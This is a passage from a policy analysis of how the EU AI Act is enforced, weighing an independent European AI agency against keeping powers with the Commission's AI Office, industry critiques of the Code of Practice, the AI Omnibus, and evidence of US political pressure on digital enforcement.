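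A 2024 judgment on Banco Popular partly reversed this trend. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had decided in 2017 to sell the failing Spanish bank for one euro, and the Commission approved the decision in less than an hour. The Court held that the technical and discretionary parts of such a decision are inseparable, so a legal challenge has to target the Commission's approval, not the agency's decision. Simoncini sees two competing models in these cases and finds it unclear when each should apply. ESMA can act alone within strict conditions, while the Single Resolution Board needs the Commission to share responsibility for its decisions.

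### Is judging systemic risk a political choice?

Bruegel considers moving enforcement out of the Commission less legally risky for the AI Act than for the DMA, because the AI Act is mainly a product law and checking whether a product conforms to rules leaves little discretion. It regards investigating, testing and establishing an infringement as technical tasks, but sees more discretion in deciding which companies fall under the rules and whether they have done enough about systemic risks. Its newsletter, *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), is more cautious and says that moving enforcement of the AI Act would "face legal hurdles".

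Palumbo goes much further, arguing that judging systemic risk is political because the AI Act protects interests such as public health and "society as a whole" without defining them. Someone has to decide what these terms cover and how much weight each interest gets. In earlier cases, the Court reserved such choices, and serious restrictions on fundamental rights, for the EU legislature. In 2012, for example, it ruled that the legislature had to be involved in rules that let border guards seize ships and detain people. Palumbo thinks a similar problem could arise if a developer reduces a systemic risk by limiting what its model tells people, since this could restrict their access to information.

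If Palumbo is right, though, the Commission should not have this discretion either. He would reserve the political choices for the Parliament and the member states in the Council, so his argument does not favor the Commission over an agency. He also acknowledges that the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, and that the restrictions on rights are more evident under the DSA.

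Systemic risks also differ in how far evidence can settle them. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives useful instructions for a chemical weapon. It is much harder to measure when persuasive chatbots harm public debate, and people will disagree about what counts as harm. The amount of discretion also varies between the powers themselves:

| Power over models | What the decision requires | Could an agency hold it alone? |
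|---|---|---|
| Request documents or test a model | Finding facts | Very likely |
| Fine a provider that withholds documents | Proving the breach and setting an amount | Likely, with clear criteria for the amount |
| Designate a model below the compute threshold | Comparing its capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models | Possibly, with tighter criteria |
| Judge whether safeguards are sufficient | Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Doubtful under the current wording |
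| Withdraw a model | Weighing the danger against the disruption | Doubtful under the current wording |

The last row shows the Commission's best legal argument. ESMA's emergency power came with detailed conditions and regular reviews. Article 93 of the AI Act requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", and sets no date for reviewing the withdrawal. If lawmakers simply transferred this power to an agency, a provider would have a serious case under *Meroni*. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by writing in conditions like ESMA's or by requiring the Commission to approve each withdrawal. The doctrine therefore limits how the EU could design an agency but does not rule one out.

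### Who holds the Commission to account

The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, if that is also a majority of its members. But it has to dismiss all the commissioners together, so it is very unlikely to do this over one dangerous model left on the market. In practice, members would question the responsible commissioner, hold hearings or set up a committee of inquiry. The Parliament can also refuse to approve how the Commission has spent its budget. Its most direct power over the AI rules is to object to delegated acts, which Article 97 of the AI Act allows within three months, or six if the Parliament extends the period. It could block a change to the 10^25 compute threshold this way, but not a decision about a particular company.

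The EU courts offer stronger protection, mainly to companies that think the Commission has gone too far. They are much less useful when the Commission does too little, for example by closing an investigation into a dangerous model. The provider would have no reason to sue, and outsiders would normally have to show that the decision affected them directly and individually, which few researchers or members of the public could do.

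In some of these cases, any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, such as an unreasonable delay or an unjustified refusal to release documents. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and publish a critical report, but cannot force it to reopen a case. The European Court of Auditors can examine whether the AI Office spends its money lawfully and effectively, but its reports usually appear long after the decisions they cover, and it cannot overturn those decisions.

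All of these bodies need to know what the Commission has done. Novelli and colleagues warn that outsiders may struggle to see how the AI Office influences the Commission's detailed rules, because the Office works inside DG CONNECT and consults outside experts. They want the Commission to document and disclose the Office's contributions. Individual cases can be even harder to follow, because the Commission does not have to publish its decisions on models or on qualified alerts. The Commission could make the democratic argument more convincing by publishing its reasons, with business secrets removed, whenever it closes a serious case without action.

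## The case for an independent European agency

Supporters of an independent agency want to separate AI enforcement from the European Commission's other work. The Commission negotiates trade agreements, funds European technology and proposes new laws, and any of these can give it a reason to treat a company too leniently or too harshly. Supporters disagree about whether the agency should cover AI alone or all digital rules, and about how soon the EU should create it.

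### Enforcing too little or too much

In March 2026 Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, examined whether an agency should take over the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act and the two platform laws, the DMA and the DSA. It recommends an agency only for the DSA. It finds no strong case yet for one to enforce the AI Act, but its argument about the Commission's incentives applies to all three laws.

On this account, the Commission could enforce too little, dropping or softening a case for fear of retaliation such as American tariffs. It could also enforce too much, penalising foreign companies unfairly in the hope of making Europe less dependent on their technology. Vague legal terms make both mistakes easier. "Systemic risk" has little settled meaning in practice, so the Commission could read it narrowly to spare one company and broadly to punish another.

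Bruegel acknowledged that there was not yet any evidence that the Commission had enforced any of the three laws incorrectly. By March 2026 the Commission had taken only three infringement decisions under the two platform laws, against Apple, Meta and X, and it could not yet enforce the rules on AI models. Outsiders would also struggle to identify cases it should have opened but did not. The case for an independent agency therefore relies on theory and on the record of other regulators.

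The theory is a simple game between the EU and the United States. The EU gains something when it enforces its rules against American companies, and the US loses a smaller amount. If the US retaliates, both sides lose from the trade war, and the EU loses more than it gained from enforcement. Suppose enforcement is worth 10 to the EU and costs the US 5, while a trade war costs the EU 30 and the US 20:

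| | US retaliates | US does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −20, US −25 | EU +10, US −5 |
| EU holds back | EU −30, US −20 | EU 0, US 0 |

Normally the EU enforces and the US does not retaliate, because each does better that way whatever the other does. But if the US credibly commits to retaliate whenever the EU enforces, the EU gets −20 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back. An independent agency takes that choice away from the Commission. The US then loses 5 if it accepts the agency's decision and 25 if it retaliates, so it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Bruegel compares this to the case of Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation in January 2026 over Ofcom's investigation of X, but the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines.

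The game covers only pressure on individual cases. The US could instead demand that the EU amend the law or cut the agency's budget, both of which European politicians would still control. The US might also accept a trade war to deter other countries from passing similar laws.

Research on existing regulators gives some support to the case for an independent agency. Koop and Hanretty, whom Bruegel cites, compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Ma and Guidi found that the benefits disappear if governments keep political control in practice. Studies of utility and financial regulators found either a benefit or no significant effect. Making the AI Office a separate legal body would therefore achieve little unless its appointments, funding and decisions were also protected from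 political control.

### Which powers would move

Bruegel models its proposed DSA agency on AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority. The heads of the national enforcement authorities would sit on a General Board. The agency would also have a smaller Executive Board, a chair and an executive director. A company could ask an Administrative Board of Review to re-examine a decision and could ultimately appeal to the EU courts.

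The Commission would keep some of its powers. The last column below applies the same division to the AI Act, which Bruegel does not itself propose:

| Power | Who would hold it under the DSA proposal | Equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which companies face the strictest rules | Commission | Designating models with systemic risk |
| Set broad principles for judging safeguards | Commission has the final word | Guidance on acceptable risk |
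| Define technical measures and audit standards | Agency | Tests and benchmarks for models |
| Demand information, inspect and audit | Agency | Requests for information and evaluations |
| Find infringements, impose fines and order remedies | Agency | Fines and corrective measures |

This division would still leave room for political pressure. An AI agency could investigate a model above the compute threshold without waiting for the Commission, because the law presumes that such a model carries systemic risk. But if a dangerous model fell below the threshold, the agency could not enforce the extra safety duties until the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. A government that wanted to protect the developer could press the Commission not to designate it.

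A new agency would also need a lot of staff. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people for its 40 financial groups. From this, Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would need 200 to 250 people for the 21 platforms and search engines then under the Commission's supervision. The estimate is a poor guide for AI because testing one advanced model for different dangers may take several specialist teams.

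An agency might lose influence over future laws, a less visible drawback that could matter more than any case it won. This is Bruegel's main reason for leaving the AI Act with the Commission for now.

Bruegel also suggests a faster route for the DSA, which is to expand the board of national enforcers that advises the Commission into an agency. The AI Board would be a worse starting point because its members need not be independent regulators. The EU would first have to change who can sit on it.

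### Other designs for an agency

The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017, and again in 2019, long before general-purpose models became the main concern. It wanted a source of technical, legal and ethical expertise. Charlotte Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, took up the idea shortly after the Commission proposed the AI Act without such an agency. She thought the EU might well create one within ten years, and described four roles it could have:

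- A coordinator would help national authorities apply the law consistently and avoid duplicating work.
- An analyser would track technical progress, collect evidence and identify gaps in the rules.
- A developer would turn such findings into policy proposals, for example by suggesting new categories of high-risk AI.
- An investigator would check whether companies and testing bodies follow the law, with a legal right to see internal documents if lawmakers gave it one.

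Stix did not examine an agency that could itself enforce the law, and left open whether an investigator should also be able to punish. The EU has since divided the four roles she described: the AI Board coordinates, the scientific panel analyses, the Commission develops policy and the AI Office investigates. Supporters of an agency mainly want it to take over investigations and the power to punish.

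Stix saw advantages in combining roles. For instance, an investigator that had helped develop a rule would know better what compliance looks like. But she wanted the body developing rules to be independent of the Commission and national governments, with a mandate that outlasted election cycles. She also warned that existing institutions are hard to change, and that a regulator unable to run its own tests may have to rely on others' claims about what the technology can do. Both warnings apply to the present Office as much as to a new agency.

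In June 2023, Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. National supervisory authorities would have run it through a management board. It would have coordinated cross-border investigations and monitored the most powerful models, but national authorities would have kept the power to impose fines. The final law kept the name but dropped the separate status, so today's Office is less independent than the one Parliament proposed, though it has much more power over companies.

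Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist member of Parliament, wants the Office to have both independence and stronger powers. He told a plenary debate in Strasbourg that it should become a full European agency with the resources and expertise to monitor, evaluate, support and control the development of advanced AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At another meeting, he complained that the Office was ineffective and not under Parliament's direct control. Turning the Office into an agency would not automatically give Parliament that control. Parliament would need a formal role in appointing the agency's head or approving its budget, and greater parliamentary control would make the agency less independent.

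In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) go much further than Vigenin. They count 171 EU digital laws, which 315 bodies enforce under 597 overlapping mandates. TikTok's recommender system, for example, has to comply with four of these laws, each with different regulators. Their proposed Digital Enforcement Agency would bring enforcement together, including the work national authorities now do.

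The proposal has three stages, according to *UE are peste 170 de legi pentru sectorul digital*, an article in the Romanian business magazine Capital. Authorities would first cooperate in a temporary forum, which the agency would later replace. The agency would become fully independent only after a reform of the EU treaties. Its proponents hope for independent enforcement from 2030, according to El Periódico's *Europa tiene un problema para aplicar sus leyes digitales* (2026). That date is ambitious, because every member state must agree to a treaty reform. Capital also mentions the cost of a new institution and the reluctance of Brussels and national governments to give up powers. An agency for AI models alone would meet less resistance from national governments, since their authorities have no power over model providers to lose.

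### One Office with two jobs

The AI Office has to supervise model providers and also help European companies develop and adopt AI. It reports to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. Technological sovereignty means relying less on technology from outside Europe, so Virkkunen is responsible both for helping European developers compete and for supervising their American rivals.

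This could bias enforcement in either direction. The Office might treat a promising European developer gently because a fine or a delayed product could scare off its investors. It might also be stricter with a foreign developer, since an order restricting that company's model would help European competitors. Even if the Office decided both cases fairly, the companies would have reason to suspect bias.

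The AI Omnibus has brought the two jobs closer together. The Office may now set up a regulatory sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In a sandbox, companies develop and test products before launch with the regulator's guidance. One aim is to speed up access to the EU market, and smaller firms get priority. The Office may later have to investigate and fine companies it has guided.

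Suppose a start-up trains its own general-purpose model and uses the sandbox to build a chatbot that screens job applicants. If the start-up follows the agreed plan and the Office's guidance in good faith, Article 57 of the AI Act protects it from fines for breaking the Act. If the chatbot turns out to discriminate against older applicants, the Office's investigators may have to conclude that their colleagues gave bad advice.

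The sandbox covers AI systems, not models, and national regulators run sandboxes too. Combining the roles has benefits, because officials who work with developers see new techniques early and learn which rules cause needless trouble. The problem is most serious when the same manager sets the priorities for both jobs, or when investigators judge a product that their own office helped to build.

Creating an agency would not remove this conflict if the agency had to both promote and supervise AI. Vigenin's agency would have to "support" the development of advanced AI as well as control it, so it could face the same problem as the present Office. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to leave promotion with the Commission and give the agency only supervision.

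### How other EU bodies do it

Like the financial supervisors ESMA and AMLA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has its own legal personality, but the three differ in how far the Commission and national governments can influence them:

| Body | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission | EU budget | Commission |
| EMA | Its management board, from candidates the Commission proposes | Mostly drug companies, through fees | Commission, after a scientific opinion from EMA |
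| ESMA | Its Board of Supervisors appoints the executive director, with Parliament's approval | Supervised firms, national regulators and the EU budget | Board of Supervisors, made up of the heads of national regulators |
| AMLA | Council appoints the chair from the Commission's candidates, after scrutiny by Parliament | Supervised firms and the EU budget | Executive Board, with a chair and five independent full-time members |

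The European Medicines Agency (EMA) shows that an agency can have a lot of influence without taking the final decision. Its scientists assess a new medicine, and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. Because EMA publishes its assessments, the Commission cannot ignore them unnoticed. A similar AI agency could test models and publish its findings, while the Commission decided on fines and withdrawals. This would largely avoid the legal limits on delegating powers to agencies, but a foreign government could still put pressure on the Commission before it decided.

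In ESMA's enforcement cases, an independent investigating officer gathers the evidence, and the Board of Supervisors, made up of national regulators, decides on the infringement and the fine. This stops the people who built the case from judging it. However, national regulators may be lenient towards companies from their own country. If an AI agency worked this way, the French regulator would have a vote on a case against Mistral, the French model developer.

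AMLA probably offers the best protection for decisions about individual companies, because full-time members decide on fines and do not represent national authorities. The Council can dismiss the chair only for serious misconduct or if she no longer meets the conditions for the job, according to Bruegel. National governments still have an important say in who becomes chair.

An AI agency would also need reliable funding. Model providers pay no supervision fee under the AI Act, while very large platforms pay one under the DSA, capped at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. Under the same cap, a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million a year, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Lawmakers would probably need to base AI developers' fees on something else, such as training compute or turnover.

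The AI Omnibus lets the Office recover the full cost of supervision from a company whose AI system breaks the rules, but this would not pay for routine work on models. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" for enforcement, but it leaves the normal budget procedure unchanged. The Office can cite this requirement in budget negotiations, but it is not guaranteed a specific sum.

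### Halfway options

The Commission could separate promotion from enforcement without creating an agency, as the think tank CERRE recommends. When the Office started work in 2024, it already had separate units for AI safety, regulation and innovation, all under one director. A stricter separation would put enforcement staff in a different department under another commissioner and keep officials who promote AI away from case files. The Commission could do this quickly by changing its own 2024 decision, since the AI Act leaves it free to organise the work.

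But the commissioners would still take the most important decisions together, and one of them is responsible for trade. Internal separation would therefore reduce the conflict between promoting AI and policing it, but it would not remove the threat of foreign retaliation.

OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, is part of the Commission but has a stronger form of independence. Its director-general serves a single seven-year term, may not take instructions from the Commission on investigations, and can take the Commission to the Court of Justice if it threatens this independence. OLAF investigates and makes recommendations but cannot impose penalties. Giving the head of the AI Office a similar status would protect decisions on which companies to investigate, while the Commission would keep control over fines.

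These options would also cost less than a new agency and disrupt current cases less. But they could delay the creation of an agency, because governments that oppose it could claim that a reorganisation had already solved the problem.

### The reviews due from 2028

The European Commission's *Article 112* requires three reviews that could lead to a change:

- By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office works, whether it has enough powers, and whether the EU should "upgrade" it and increase its resources.
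- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency.
- By 2 August 2031, it must assess enforcement again and, where appropriate, propose changes, which may include an agency.

The AI Omnibus left this timetable unchanged. The 2028 review is the first opportunity to give the Office more protection or stronger powers. The review does not explicitly have to consider an agency, although the word "upgrade" is broad enough to include one. The 2028 evaluation goes to Parliament and the Council, but Article 112 does not require the Commission to publish it. The Commission must publish the 2029 report.

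In each review, the Commission will assess an arrangement that gives it power. Article 112 requires it to take account of the views of Parliament, the Council, the AI Board and other relevant sources, but the Commission writes the conclusions. Only the Commission can propose the law that would create an agency. A majority of Parliament's members can request a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons.

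The Commission has recently sought more enforcement power. On 11 November 2026, it proposed giving itself the power to investigate large breaches of consumer law directly and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The next day, Parliament passed a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133. The resolution proposed a small observatory within Parliament to study the effects of AI laws at no extra cost, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. An observatory could help members question the Commission before the 2028 review, but it would have no power over companies.

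National governments have generally been more reluctant than Parliament to create independent enforcement agencies, but ministers from 13 EU countries planned to discuss a single digital regulator at a meeting in October 2025, according to Bruegel. Whether that interest leads to a law may depend on timing. If the next European elections take place in June, the 2029 report will be due less than two months later, so the outgoing Commission would probably write it and leave the next one to decide what to do.

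Even a quick decision would take years to have an effect. AMLA should be fully operational about seven years after the Commission proposed it in July 2021. If the Commission proposed an AI agency as soon as the 2028 review was due, and setting it up took as long, the agency would be fully operational in about 2035.

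## The case for limiting the AI Office's reach

Critics in industry and Washington think the EU has given the AI Office too much discretion over AI models, and moving its powers to an agency would not satisfy them. Most made their case in 2025, while independent experts were writing the Code of Practice and before the Commission could enforce the rules. They argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act, that important terms were too vague and that companies had too little time to prepare.

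### What the critics said

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025), but he did not specify which measures. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that he also predicted this "over-reach" would throttle the most advanced models in Europe. Tech Policy Press points out that Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the experts finished the text. The refusal is therefore weak evidence against the final Code, although Meta may have disliked the drafts and seen too little improvement.

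xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). This is almost the reverse of Meta's complaint, because xAI accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models and rejected the two that apply to every provider. Google signed all three. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final version suited Europe's economy better than the first draft, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing AI in Europe.

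The US government wanted the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least rewrite the Code. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a formal US note of April 2025 asked for a more flexible Code that stayed closer to the Act, protected trade secrets better and clarified its relationship to EU copyright law. The US also wrote to several European governments, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). PYMNTS reported that it offered to send technical experts to explain its position. These requests concerned the content of the rules, unlike the US trade threats.

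### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is formally correct, since no company has to sign, but the Code could still ask signatories for more than the Act requires.

The charge of over-reach looks weak on copyright. The Code bars companies from training on pirated material and requires them to respect writers' and artists' requests to leave their work out, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. Article 53 of the Act already requires a policy for respecting such requests. Article 53 does not mention piracy, but the EU's general copyright exception for text and data mining covers only works that the company has lawful access to. xAI may have had other provisions in mind.

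*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on an early draft, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The charge of over-reach is stronger for the Code's provisions on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but does not say that outsiders must do it. A recital mentions independent external testing "as appropriate", but this does not create a duty. The final Code nevertheless expects signatories to use independent evaluators except in some cases, such as when a model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed.

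The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. If they had all signed the Code, the Office was asking about a commitment they had accepted. The Office would have more trouble fining a non-signatory for relying on its own staff if their tests were good enough.

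### How voluntary is the Code?

The law firm Paul Weiss sums up the position of companies that stay outside the Code as "The Code is King". These companies have to report to the AI Office how their own measures meet the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. They can also expect more questions, and possibly requests for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

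The critics are largely right about the practical effect. If a company has to measure itself against the Code, the Code becomes the standard even for those that rejected it. A developer that finds a different but equally safe way to test for cyber risks may use it, but has to do extra work to prove that the method is as good, while a signatory can just follow the text.

However, the Act lets companies comply by other means, and additional questions are not a penalty. The Commission's reason for asking them is plausible. The scrutiny would become unfair if the Office used it to push companies into signing. A critic would fear this pressure, and Christoph notes that visibly closer scrutiny of non-signatories would give Meta and others an incentive to sign.

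Another law firm, William Fry, warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of a two-tier system during the first year, with the Commission lenient towards signatories and everyone else facing immediate legal risk. The difference was smaller in practice, because the Commission could not fine either group until August 2026.

The August requests are an early test of how the Office treats companies that have not signed the Code. Mondaq reports that the Office sent questions about transparency and copyright to more than 30 companies. These companies had not published a summary of their training data, which the Act requires of all GPAI providers, and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. Neither criterion depends on signing the Code. This suggests that the Office was pursuing missing summaries rather than targeting companies for not signing,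 though one round of requests does not rule out harsher treatment of non-signatories later.

Companies also have some power over the Code. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not among them. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will have to ask them to sign again if it updates the text. Tech Policy Press argues that some EU officials measured the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, made a similar accusation in a report covered in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

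Meta did sign a separate code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026, although Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many different labels would confuse people and make regulation more complex. Staying outside that code may be harder than staying outside the one for AI models. According to PPC Land, companies that don't sign may have to convince regulators in several countries that their measures are adequate, while a model provider has to convince only the AI Office.

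### The vagueness of "systemic risk"

The heaviest duties in the Act depend on the term "systemic risk", but the Act does not specify how likely or how large a harm has to be for a risk to count as systemic. Bruegel also finds the term poorly defined.

In July 2026 the Commission gave a more specific list of risks, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It named loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and threats to fundamental rights. The first four match the risks that signatories of the Code must always assess. Threats to fundamental rights are a much broader category and could include discrimination, surveillance or limits on free speech.

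This last category had already caused a dispute in March 2025, when people who had negotiated the Act for the EU's lawmakers objected to a draft of the Code. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they insisted the law had always covered. Meta, by contrast, thought the Code went too far beyond the Act. Because these negotiators had no product to protect, their letter may be the best evidence that the term is vague.

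The vagueness matters more for judging whether safeguards are good enough than for deciding which companies fall under the rules. A provider can calculate whether its model has passed 10^25 operations, and the Commission has much discretion only when designating models below that threshold. For safeguards, the Code asks signatories to define levels of risk for their models in advance and justify which ones they consider acceptable. This gives companies flexibility, but the Office can still decide later that a company set its limits too high.

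A closed list of dangers with fixed limits would be more predictable, but it would go out of date quickly, and developers could ignore new dangers that were not on the list. The present wording is a problem for the Commission too, because a fine based on an unclear duty would be easier to overturn. Under EU law, companies must be able to foresee what conduct can lead to a fine. The Commission's first fines would be easier to defend if they were for breaches of clear duties, such as the duty to report a serious incident.

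### Trade secrets and the security of access

In 2025, critics worried mainly about the information companies would have to share under the Code. The Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations gave them a stronger argument, because it lets the Commission request a model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights of an advanced model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a leak could endanger the public as well as the company's business.

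Every additional copy of a model's weights, and every additional person with access to them, gives attackers another target. The Act already requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, and the EU treaties oblige officials to keep business secrets even after they leave their jobs. A company could also sue the EU for damages if the Commission unlawfully let its secrets leak, but compensation would not recover stolen weights.

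The Office could reduce this risk by testing the model on the provider's own servers, as the 2026 regulation allows, so that the weights stay there. However, if the Commission has the provider switch off its logs to keep the tests secret, it will be harder to tell later whether an evaluator copied something. A sealed log, which a third party would open only after a suspected leak, could protect both sides. The Commission could also start with the least intrusive access it needs to answer its question.

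The objection does not apply equally to every provider. If a company has already published a model's weights, giving an evaluator a copy creates no new risk of theft, although the training data and source code may still be secret. The Office also has reason to care about security, since its August requests asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks.

### Several roles in one office

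The AI Office takes part in almost every stage of regulating a model. It appointed the 13 experts who led the drafting of the Code, then assessed with the AI Board whether the Code was adequate. It helped write the Commission's guidelines on which models the law covers. It chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code, monitors whether they follow it, and prepares fines for those that break the rules. An official who helped write a guideline may be reluctant to accept a company's argument that it is wrong.

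The Commission can point to the consultation on the Code, which involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The drafters used the feedback and described their third draft as simpler and more streamlined, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Such wide input makes it less likely that the Office wrote the rules it wanted, but it does not separate the people who interpret the Code from those who build cases.

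The courts provide more protection, because they can reject the Commission's reading of the Act, whatever its guidelines say. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice also held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without good reasons. A company that relied on the Office's guidance would therefore have a better defence than one that had to guess what a vague law meant. But before a court rules, a provider may have to change or withdraw a model because of an interpretation that turns out to be wrong.

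### Requests for delay and the AI Omnibus

In early July 2025, 46 executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The executives, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, argued that complex rules would hold back both European AI developers and the industries that use AI. Silicon Canals reports that the pause would have covered the duties for GPAI models and high-risk systems until practical standards and guidance were ready.

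They had a good argument about timing. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* gave 2 May as the expected date for the final version, but the Code appeared on 10 July, 23 days before companies' duties began. According to IAPP, Poland raised a possible pause, the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, and Virkkunen considered some form of delay. The Commission eventually refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). For models, the year without fines gave companies some of the time they wanted. Mistral had asked for a pause but still signed the Code.

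Four months later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which gave the companies much of what they had asked for on high-risk systems. The final law delayed most of those rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by one year. It did much less for critics of the Office's power over models:

| Objection | What the AI Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| Companies need more time for high-risk systems | Postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
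| Model providers need more time | Kept the existing dates for their duties and for enforcement |
| "Systemic risk" is too vague | Left the definition unchanged |
| Non-signatories face closer scrutiny | Did not address this |
| Access to models endangers trade secrets and security | Left the power to evaluate models in place |
| The Office has too many roles | Added responsibility for more AI systems and a regulatory sandbox |

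The US government still opposes international AI regulation because it believes such rules hold back innovation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen acknowledged this in autumn 2026 but replied that well-designed rules build the trust that innovation depends on. She said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules.

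## Whether political pressure shapes enforcement

American officials have repeatedly threatened the EU with tariffs over its digital rules, which gives the European Commission a reason to treat American companies leniently. It is hard to tell whether it has done so, because nobody can directly observe whether an enforcer with no trade policy to protect would have decided differently on the same facts, or reached the same decision sooner. The Commission had not fined any AI model provider by late November 2026, so the evidence has to come from its other cases against technology companies, mainly under the two platform laws, the DMA and the DSA.

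### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of political pressure would be a document or public statement showing that someone changed or delayed a decision for reasons unrelated to the case. Anonymous officials are a weaker source, because people who lose an internal argument have a motive to leak their version of it. Timing alone proves very little, because the EU and the US are nearly always negotiating, so almost any decision will fall close to a summit or a tariff deadline.

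Inaction leaves the least evidence, but statistics from enough cases can reveal a bias that no single case would show. Bruegel cites a 2019 study by Lambert, which found that US bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. The platform laws have so far produced too few decisions for such a study.

### Four companies under the platform laws

The DMA sets rules on fair competition for the largest platforms, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The DSA covers illegal content and other online risks, with fines of up to 6% of that turnover. The table covers five decisions against four companies. Its figures come from the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) and, for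 X, Reporter.gr. The maximums for Apple and Meta are estimates based on their published 2024 revenue, and Google's is based on Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's turnover.

| Case | Opened | Decided | Fine | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (DSA) | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | 6% of turnover |
| Apple, app store (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | €500 million | About €36 billion |
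| Meta, use of personal data (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | €200 million | About €15 billion |
| Google, search results (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | €460 million | More than €30 billion |
| Google, app store (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | €430 million | More than €30 billion |

X does not publish its turnover, so outsiders cannot tell how close its fine came to the limit. €120 million would be the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

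Each DMA fine was about 1% to 1.5% of the maximum. The Commission rarely comes near the maximum in any field, so these low percentages do not prove timidity. They are also similar, which gives little reason to think that the Commission treated Google more leniently than Apple or Meta. It took all these decisions after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the percentages do not show what it would have done without American pressure.

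The Commission opened the Apple, Meta and Google cases on the same day and under the same law, which sets a 12-month target for a decision. It took 13 months to decide the Apple and Meta cases and almost 28 to decide the Google case. The Commission and its critics explain the extra 15 months differently.

### The four-day delay in September 2025

The best-documented case of political interference also concerns Google, though it arose under competition law. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, planned to fine the company on 1 September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected, and the Commission held the decision back. Two days later, Crofts (2025) quoted him in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine* as calling the use of internal procedures "nothing out of the ordinary".

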